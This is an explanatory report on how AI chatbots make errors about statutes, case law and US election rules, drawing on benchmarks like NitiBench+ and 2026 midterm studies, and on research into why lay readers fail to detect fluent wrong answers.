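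*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), cited in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

Demir's own tests suggest that current models have learned much more case law than they can be trusted to cite. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74% of the time when given only a case's citation and five options, compared with 20% for random guessing. In another test, Demir gave six chat models a passage from a court opinion and a list of holdings in which "none of these" replaced the correct one. The models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of cases, with Gemini having the lowest rate.

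### Bills

A bill in the US Congress keeps its number however many times its text changes before it becomes law. H.R. 3590 began in the House of Representatives in 2009 as the Service Members Home Ownership Tax Act, which concerned a tax credit for home buyers in the armed forces. The Senate replaced its entire text, and in March 2010 it became law as the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act, often called Obamacare. An answer that H.R. 3590 helps soldiers buy homes describes the bill as introduced rather than the law.

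Most bills change less drastically, which makes a mistake harder to notice. An answer may describe a penalty or exemption from the committee's version that a later amendment removed. If the amendment came after the model's training, the answer can reflect it only if the model uses search or is given the text. Someone who asks about "the bill" may not realise that the answer depends on the version.

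Congressional staff already use chatbots when working on bills. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill contained part of a pasted chatbot reply, including the time and the words "Claude responded". Anna Paulina Luna, the Florida Republican who proposed the amendment, said most staff use such tools.

No study from 2026 seems to have measured how often models answer questions about pending bills wrongly from memory. The closest evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service, which provides research for Congress. Legis1, a website that covers Congress, reports that the service spent two years testing six language models on bill summaries, and that fewer than 3% of the 3,000 summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. A model asked for a summary normally receives the bill's text, so the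 test may not have measured memory. An accurate summary could also fail for being badly organised or slanted, so far fewer summaries may have contained false statements than failed.

*AI-Voyager* (2026) describes an experiment in which people questioned a chatbot about bills assigned to them. The chatbot could draw on policy documents, and the final questions tested the participants' understanding of the bills, so the experiment does not measure what the model could recall.

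## What changes when the model can search or is given the text

A model is much less likely to invent an article number when the text of the law is in its prompt, whether from a search or pasted in by the user. But the text may come from the wrong state or year, and the model may misread it or cite it for something it does not contain.

### From the question to the citation

In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court decided a case about a woman who had died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed her old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because section 77 quater of the Social Security Act did not include siblings among the heirs who could receive the money. An amendment added siblings in 2015. The case is one of 1,670 in *NitiBench+*, which tests models on questions that Thai courts have decided.

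When a law student asks a chatbot whether the sister should have received the money, the model has to decide whether to search and what to search for. If its query leaves out the year, the results will probably show the current law, under which a sister can claim. Four of the 33 models in the NitiBench+ ranking had a search tool but never used it.

The search engine then compares the query with the documents in its index. Some engines match keywords, while others turn the query and each document into lists of numbers and look for the closest lists. Neither method can find a document that is missing from the index, so searching an index of current law will not find repealed acts. When a news story is new, the only pages about it may be false. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a clip from October 2026, probably altered with AI, that spread an unfounded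 accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks disinformation, asked about it. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the clip, AFP tried the same tools, which then cited the fact-checkers.

Election campaigns now publish material specifically so that chatbots will pick it up and repeat it, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

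The system then has to choose among the pages it has found. For the student's question, these might include section 77 quater, the general inheritance rules in the Civil and Commercial Code, and a report of the lower court's judgment, which had held that the money was part of the estate and passed to the heirs under those general rules. All of these pages concern the right subject, but the Supreme Court relied on section 77 quater and overturned the lower court on this point. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a legal document's relevance depends on its place, its date and any special conditions, and that similar wording is a poor guide to these.

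A system can easily choose a page from the wrong place when rules vary by location, as American election rules do. Poll workers make marks on ballots in North Carolina but not in Maryland, so a page that is accurate for one state misleads voters in the other. Scriber (2026), in *Before the Ballot Box, a Ballot Bot?*, warns that general chatbots may draw on unofficial sources or apply another state's rules.

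A model given the right page may still misread it. Lawyers write for other lawyers and leave much of the background unstated. Magesh and colleagues also write that when a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may follow the general rule instead of the document in its prompt, because its training data may have contained far more text about the general rule. For example, a model could miss that section 77 quater left siblings out, because close relatives usually inherit.

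The model's answer combines text it has just read, what it learned in training, and what the question assumes. It can also merge facts about different people. When researchers asked Claude why voters should elect Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, it called him a former school superintendent, which was true of someone else. AFP's account does not show whether Claude mixed up two pages it had read or two things it learned in training, and a user could not have told from the answer either.

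Finally, the system attaches citations. The student might read that the sister was entitled to the money as the closest living relative, with a link to section 77 quater. That section does govern the lump sum, but in 2014 it gave siblings nothing. Magesh and colleagues found a similar error in Westlaw's AI research tool. The tool cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as stating that the deadlines in those rules are jurisdictional, meaning that a court loses its power over a matter once a deadline has passed. The rules contain no such paragraph. The claim is probably wrong as well, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional.

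Citations that do not support the answer are common outside law too. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in early 2026, in which Google's AI Overview answered general questions. In 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the underlying model, the sources it cited did not support its statements. A reader cannot confirm such a statement by following the link, even if it is true. In an earlier test described in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, the Tow Center at Columbia University asked eight AI search tools to identify news articles and credit their sources. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly.

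### Commercial legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research software have claimed that retrieval almost eliminates hallucinations. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero" in the company's AI tool. Magesh and colleagues tested such claims by putting more than 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database. They published their plan before the test and checked the answers by hand.

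The three commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so the bankruptcy answer would have counted even if its statement about deadlines had been true.

Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions, meaning it declined to answer, did not address the question or gave correct information without a source. Its hallucination rate includes these responses in the total, so it understates how often the complete answers were hallucinated. If at least 17% of all its responses were hallucinated and fewer than 40% were complete, then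 more than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinated.

One question contained the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, which she had joined. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information about the case. The decision is famous and the published judgment lists the dissenting justices, so neither poor documentation nor a missing text can explain this error.

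Lexis+ AI made a different kind of mistake on abortion law when it applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. As with a repealed article, looking up the case would not by itself reveal the error.

The questions were meant to reveal weaknesses, so lawyers may see fewer errors in everyday use. The products have also changed since the study, and GPT-4 is now an old baseline. Later research does not cover these products, but it shows that access to the text still does not prevent errors. For example, the legal agents that Zhou and colleagues tested often made legal errors even though they could look up the exact text of an article. NitiBench+ tested much stronger models, but with a search tool that its own researchers built.

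### Thai law from memory, with search and with the text

The NitiBench+ ranking of November 2026 separately measures how well models remember, find and apply the law, abilities that a test of a finished product mixes together. Each of the 33 models answered questions from 500 decided cases, first from memory, then with a tool that searched the law in force on the date of the decision, and then with the sections the court had relied on already in the prompt.

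Three other AI models graded each answer from 0 to 10 under the Thai Bar Council's marking rules, and the median grade was the final score. An answer with the wrong verdict can earn at most 4 points. A score of 7 or 8 requires the right verdict and good reasoning.

| Model | Score from memory | Score with search | Score with the court's sections | Non-existent sections, from memory | Non-existent sections, with search |
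|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.56 | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 2.91 | 5.43 | 6.48 | 11.1% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.08 | 4.80 | 5.89 | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.78 | 53.0% | 6.7% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.90 | 23.8% | 23.8% |

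The last two columns give the percentage of each model's cited sections that do not exist. From memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented more than half of those it cited. With search, Nemotron's share fell to 6.7%. All 13 proprietary models were at or near zero with search, but not all of them were from memory, where GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal's share was 11.1%.

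A model that remembers the law as well as Claude Fable 5.1 therefore hardly needs search to avoid inventing sections. The fabrication rates for the Saudi data protection law are not directly comparable, because the models in NitiBench+ and the Japanese bar examination test could choose which sections to cite.

About four fifths of the invented citations named a law that is not in the Thai statute book, and the rest named a real law but a section it does not have. The count excludes citations that the researchers' database could not confirm or rule out, such as those to ministerial regulations. It also excludes citations to real but wrong sections, so judging whether an answer cites the right law requires a different measure.

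NitiBench+ compares the sections a model cites with those the court relied on. With search, Claude Fable 5.1 cited on average 88% of the court's sections, but only 39% of the sections it cited were ones the court had relied on. The extra sections are not necessarily mistakes, and many come from the same act as one of the court's. Citing extra law generally did little harm to a model's grade. It may do more harm to a reader without legal training, who has to work out which of several real sections decides the question.

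The best score with search was 7.78, and no model scored higher than 8.04 when the prompt included the sections of law the court relied on. The remaining difficulty was applying the law to the facts. With those sections in the prompt, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers and the open models in 39% to 79%, so a user who pastes in the right section can still get the wrong result.

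Search helped most when a model knew little but used the tool well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, scored 3.79 from memory and 6.39 with search, as high as when it was given the court's sections. It searched about 18 times per case. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only 0.38 points because it already knew most of what it needed. Searching more often did not by itself raise a model's rank.

Six models did worse with the tool than without it. Four of them never used it, and a fifth used it in about one case in three. The sixth, Pathumma 8B, searched nearly three times per case but could not use what it found. A model with "legal" in its name will not necessarily look up the law. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, one of the four that never searched, is Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with further training on Thai legal text. Nemotron searched about three times per case and scored 0.58 points higher than the legal version.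 GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, by contrast, searched more than its general version and scored 0.63 points higher with the tool, although after its legal training it was slightly worse at answering legal questions from memory.

Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. Most of the leading models answered each question only once, and the three graders come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models hold the top seven places. The graders did not know which model had written an answer, but a grader may still prefer a familiar style. The citation figures do not depend on the graders, because whether a section exists is a matter of record.

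### The current text and the text in force

The search tool in the ranking returned only law that was in force on the date of each decision. Ordinary search engines do not do this, and the difference affects many cases. NitiBench+ checked 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts and found that about half cited law that Parliament had since amended or repealed, including two thirds of those from the Supreme Court.

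Thirteen open models received the right sections of the law for all 1,670 cases, once in the version in force at the time of the decision and once in the version current on 1 September 2026. When a section had been amended, using the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points out of 10. When the law had been repealed, there was no current text to supply, and the average score fell by 0.79 points. When the law had not changed, the difference was 0.01 points.

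Using the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points across 428 cases in which an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but did not lower them across 331 cases in which only the wording had changed. For example, an amendment to the Civil and Commercial Code replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in the section that divides marital property equally on divorce. A question about how to divide two plots of land has the same answer under both versions. An amendment to section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act did change the rule, although it altered only a cross-reference. The old text protected honest buyers from "the two preceding sections", while the new one protects them only from section 115. A buyer whose purchase a court has cancelled under section 114 is therefore protected only by the old text.

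The average loss was a quarter of a point, and in most cases the verdict stayed the same. On amended law, models agreed with the court in 59.2% of answers when they had the text then in force and 57.6% when they had the current text. On repealed law, agreement fell from 58.4% to 53.9%. The larger loss was in the reasoning, which a reader might use in a letter or an appeal even when the conclusion is right.

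The models that did best with the correct text also tended to lose the most. Muse Glimmer, the strongest of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. The researchers attribute this to strong models building their answers on the text they receive. If so, the choice of text will matter more as models improve.

Checking the section number does not reveal this error, because the number is usually the same in both versions. In the cases where the rule had changed, the overlap between the sections a model cited and those the court relied on stayed nearly the same.

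Searching an index of past law recovered only part of the loss, 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. That index returned the court's sections 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the index of current law. The researchers recommend that developers keep repealed laws in the index and have the search software filter by date, instead of relying on an instruction to the model.

These experiments concern disputes about past events. A tenant who wants to know how much notice she must give next month needs the current text, but the search may find an old copy. NitiBench+ does not measure how often that happens. A tenant in a dispute about a notice she gave three years ago may need the old text, and the official website may show her only the new one. Pasting in the law solves the problem for either tenant only if she checks that the version she pastes applies to the relevant date.

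### Voting rules in the 2026 elections

Researchers used the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 to test chatbots on election rules that differ between states and change from year to year. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools in October, and NPR reported the results. AFP reported a study of eight models by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models and had tested four chatbots in May. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) gives figures from a study by the Brennan Center for Justice, and CyberScoop reports two rounds of tests by States United.

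| Study | What the figure counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October 2026 | Answers on how to vote that were outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | All answers with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | All answers with a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Forum AI, autumn 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | almost 40% |
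| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | Answers with at least one factual error | 32.5% |
| ISD, September 2026 | Answers to general English prompts that were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| ISD, September 2026 | Answers to the same prompts that were inaccurate | 6% |
| States United, 2025 | Answers with a verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
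| States United, 2026 | The same, in three states | 0% (both) |

Both IFPG and Forum AI found errors that could make someone miss a deadline and lose the chance to vote. In Forum AI's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the deadline was a week earlier. In an IFPG test seen by NPR, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail in Michigan that were later than the real ones.

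Different definitions of an error explain some of the gap between 5.1% and almost 40%. IFPG's 5.1% includes only clear factual errors, and it roughly doubles when misleading claims are counted too. In ISD's study, 16% of the answers were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Its error rate could therefore be quoted as 29% or as 6%, depending on what counts as an error. ISD considers that 12% of the answers could meaningfully mislead a voter, which is its most useful figure for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot.

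The length of an answer also matters when one error is enough to fail it. Suppose each statement in an answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with five statements then has about a 10% chance of an error, and an answer with 20 has about a 33% chance. Two studies could therefore find very different error rates for the same chatbot if one asked for a date and the other for a candidate's record. The available accounts do not give the length of the answers, so it is unclear whether length explains much of the gap.

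Error rates also depend on which questions and products are tested. Forum AI found more errors in answers about how to vote than in answers about candidates. In the IFPG study, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors. On questions about voting, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. An average over seven products is a poor measure of any one of them, and adding or dropping a weak one would change it considerably.

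The grading is hardest to compare. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI asked, the full list of models or how it scored the answers. More is known about the company's test in May, which Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes as covering 3,136 prompts on news and current affairs and 12,542 "expert-judged" responses. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, an AI model that the company had built with advice from experts graded them. An automatic grader can apply one standard to thousands of answers, but it can also count a harmless difference in wording as an error, and no published check shows how often this one did.

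The May test also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. That finding depends on the same grader, but it is a reason not to treat a well-cited answer as verified.

None of this makes the 40% figure wrong, but that figure does not measure the chance that a chatbot will cause someone to lose a vote. NPR reports that errors in 5.9% of answers, apparently those on how to vote, could lead a person to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. For someone with a practical question about voting, the 5.9% and 13.9% figures are more informative than either headline rate.

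### Testing through the API

An Anthropic spokesperson objected to the IFPG results, saying that the researchers had done part of the work through an application programming interface (API), so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. An API lets a program send questions straight to a model. The public website or app can add its own instructions, search settings and links to official information, so the same model may answer differently there. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface in a separate internal test, and that the results were similar.

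The objection is reasonable in principle, and companies have made it before. In 2024, more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics judged five models' answers to 26 questions about voting and found more than half inaccurate. Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* quotes Meta's reply that the findings were "meaningless" because the study had used a developer model instead of the company's public product. Google also complained that the test had used its API instead of the Gemini app.

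IFPG's comparison directly addresses the objection. If the comparison was sound, missing safeguards do not explain Claude's high error rate. But NPR gives no figures from it, so readers cannot judge whether it was large enough to detect a difference. Publishing both sets of answers would let them check.

The distinction is likely to matter more as companies connect their public products to official data. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now uses information about registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local election officials. The underlying model, tested through an API, would not necessarily have that information, and ChatGPT might not have had it in early October either.

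Error rates can fall quickly. When States United repeated its test in 2026 in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, it found no factual errors in the answers from Google AI or ChatGPT. This result suggests that chatbots can avoid mistakes on standard questions with an official answer. The retest covered only three states and two products, so it does not contradict other researchers' findings of errors elsewhere.

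A team at the University of Maryland is trying to avoid wrong answers by limiting its chatbot's sources. The chatbot, VIOLETS, uses information from the election boards of Maryland and Montgomery County, and its developers require every answer to be traceable to one of the boards' web pages, documents or manuals. Scriber reports that the team was still comparing it with the official websites in late October 2026. A chatbot like this is unlikely to tell a Maryland voter that poll workers will mark her ballot as they do in North Carolina. It can still misread a manual, and if the boards have not updated a page, it will repeat the old rule and cite the page correctly.

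## Why a reader without background does not notice the error

A Maryland voter who receives an outdated voting rule with a correct link sees the same fluent prose, specific instructions and official source as any other voter. She may take these as signs that the answer is right, but they are evidence of that only if wrong answers have them less often than right ones.

### When a cue is evidence

A cue is a feature of an answer that a reader can observe without knowing the subject, such as a section number or a confident tone. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the chance that an answer is right once the reader has seen the cue:

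P(right | cue) = P(cue | right) · P(right) / [P(cue | right) · P(right) + P(cue | wrong) · P(wrong)]

P(right) and P(wrong) are the chances, before she saw the cue, that the answer was right or wrong. P(cue | right) is the share of right answers that have the cue, and P(cue | wrong) is the share of wrong answers that have it.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about the invented Harbour Moorings Act and gets 40 of them right. The table shows how much three different cues would help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

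| Cue | Right answers with the cue | Wrong answers with the cue | Chance that an answer with the cue is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It names a section | 38 of 40 (95%) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 38/95 = 40% |
| It gives a detailed explanation | 36 of 40 (90%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 36/81 = 44% |
| It agrees with what a harbour lawyer remembers of the Act | 36 of 40 (90%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 36/42 = 86% |

The section number makes the answer easier to check, but it is equally common in right and wrong answers, so the chance that the answer is right stays at 40%. The explanation is weak evidence and raises that chance by about four points. A missing explanation would be stronger evidence that the answer is wrong, since only 4 of the 19 answers without one are right, but a reader rarely sees such an answer. The lawyer learns far more than other readers from the same words because she can compare them with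 something outside the answer.

Weak cues also add up to less than they seem to. A reader might count the explanation, the fluent prose and the confident tone as three separate reasons to believe an answer. If each were as informative as the explanation and they occurred independently, together they would raise the chance that the answer is correct from 40% to about 54%. If they always occur together, the chance rises only to 44%, the same as with the explanation alone.

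The reader can make a bigger mistake before she sees any cue. If she has mostly asked about famous statutes, she may have learned that the chatbot is right nine times out of ten. If she assumes the same 90% for this Act, the explanation raises her confidence to about 92%, although the true figure is 44%. She cannot tell from the answer how rarely the Act appears in the model's training text.

These cues are often more reliable in human writing. A solicitor who gives a section number has usually looked it up, and one who hasn't will tend to be vague. A language model can produce a number and three paragraphs of reasons whether or not it has learned the rule. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that post-training may make this worse. People prefer long, detailed explanations, so a model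 trained on their preferences may learn to write convincing ones for wrong answers too. A model's stated confidence can be just as uninformative. The fabricated Saudi citations came with almost the same average confidence as the correct ones.

### Judging an expert without being one

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't assess their claims directly, so Goldman looked for indirect evidence: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each one, what credentials they have, whether they have an interest in the outcome, and how often they have been right before. He was wary of quick, smooth replies, because a practised debater can give them without knowing more.

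Goldman applies Bayes' rule to agreement. If a follower would believe an expert whether or not the expert was right, the follower's agreement adds no evidence that the expert is right. This is a reason for caution when two chatbots give the same answer, because they learned from similar text and may make the same mistake.

A good track record is stronger evidence, but a novice can use it only if he can tell whether earlier answers were right. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still watch for the eclipse they predict. But a tenant who asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal may learn that the answer was wrong only when the court rejects her appeal as late.

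People who catch a source's errors on a subject they know may still trust it on subjects they don't. In a 2002 talk, the novelist Michael Crichton described a reader who finds many mistakes in a newspaper article on his own subject, then turns the page and trusts the next article, on a subject he doesn't know. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. He gave only an anecdote, without data. The reader's trust may also be more reasonable than it seems, since a different journalist probably wrote the next article.

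One survey gives some idea of how chatbot users react to the errors they notice. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. About 68% of the users said they had experienced a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. When asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss.

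The 49% is not necessarily evidence of Crichton's amnesia, because some respondents had been sceptical from the start. One wrote that they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in an unfamiliar area. The survey can't show how many errors people missed, because nobody can report an error they did not notice. As one respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

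Few people seem to check a chatbot's answers routinely. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without verifying it.

### Confidence and the length of an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones when they have only the answer and its explanation. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

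In the part of the study that used the models' ordinary explanations, the 122 participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 that guessing would give. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but most of that information did not reach the reader. Participants were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions.

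For the other 179 participants, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The added length did not help people spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference. People treated length as informative, although it was an uninformative cue like the one in the calculation above.

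Participants' confidence in an answer fell sharply when its explanation began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's own confidence, and in that subset people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

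The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because they are old and the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. A newer chatbot would make fewer errors on such questions, but the remaining errors would be no easier to notice.

### Legal advice from a chatbot and from lawyers

On legal questions, the reader may prefer the chatbot's answer to a lawyer's. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, wrote 18 short questions on British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o answered each question, as did one of three lawyers who specialised in those areas. People without legal training then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

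Fifty people who did not know who had written each answer rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. The effect size, the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people, was 0.55. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 70% of people would have rated ChatGPT's advice higher. In a repeat with 78 new people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82, and the effect size was 0.37. Another 50 people, who knew the source, rated the two about the same. These effects are modest and come from a hypothetical question, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if readers could sense that lawyers are more reliable.

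When Schneiders and colleagues asked another 110 people to guess whether a chatbot or a person had written each answer, the participants did slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). But recognising a chatbot's style is a different skill from recognising its mistakes.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so length cannot explain why people preferred ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT's answers were harder to read, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Lawyers also hedge, partly because a client can sue them.

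One of the questions shows how hedging can work against the better answer. A man wrote that his father had a ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT replied that this section makes it an offence to cause an unnecessary obstruction, and built a defence on that. The lawyer began by presuming that the notice referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns orders that restrict traffic on particular roads. The lawyer had corrected a false premise that ChatGPT accepted, but to the son, ChatGPT's reply matched the wording of his question, while the lawyer's started with a guess and a different statute.

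In another question, someone says the council has refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying and cited section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 as a power to enforce such conditions. That section covers planning obligations, which are agreements that developers typically make with councils. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special rules apply to the property. A reader who followed ChatGPT's advice could replace a lawful fence.

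The study shows that people can be more willing to act on legal advice for reasons unrelated to whether its source is qualified. It does not show that they preferred wrong advice, because Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of either set of answers.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations could expose an error, because they give the reader more to examine. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 adults in the United States in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and saw a response to each from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

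| Theta's response | People followed it when it was right | People followed it when it was wrong | Participants' final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the researchers' accuracy figures for right and wrong responses. An explanation made people follow Theta more often, even when it was wrong. It still raised overall accuracy a little, because it led more people to accept right answers than wrong ones. Overall accuracy was highest with sources alone.

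People followed the bare wrong answers more often than the bare right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They took 12 facts from books of surprising trivia, choosing ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had gotten right, so the wrong answer was the one most people already found plausible. On ordinary questions, people would probably follow wrong answers less than 83% of the time. The choice of questions may be more realistic for law, because readers have little reason to doubt a plausible wrong answer when the real rule conflicts with common sense, as the old Thai rule that excluded siblings did.

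Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. A reader can notice this without knowing any geography. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Contradiction is thus a useful cue, but most people missed or ignored it. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is not a proper experiment. A fabricated legal answer, such as "Article 1062 governs joint marital debts, so both spouses must pay", often contains no contradiction.

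The links helped less than they could have, because 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When answers came with sources but no explanation, people opened a link for 28.2% of Theta's right answers and 27.9% of its wrong ones, so something other than suspicion of an error made them look. People who opened a source for a wrong answer ended up with the right answer only 37% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When they did not open one, the figure was 24%, but some of this difference may reflect the kind of person who opens links.

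In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people questioned ChatGPT themselves and described their thinking. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and the participants accepted nine of these replies. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examined which kind of explanation misleads people. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. They could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problem themselves. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

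People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an argument that the answer was right accepted 58.0%, and those who read arguments for and against it accepted 46.9%. Of the answers people accepted, 53% were right when they saw only the answer and 59% were right when they read arguments on both sides, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and the model's written reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. With the full written reasoning, people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, about the same as with no explanation, and 75.0% of right ones, compared with 60.4% with no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is around 14 points, larger than any difference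 in how often people accepted wrong answers. The result for two-sided arguments is promising but needs a bigger trial.

Closer reading may not solve the problem either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate chatbots' answers over three rounds of tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, and well-written wrong answers passed as credible. They also confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. Unlike ordinary users, these people had the specific job of judging the answers.

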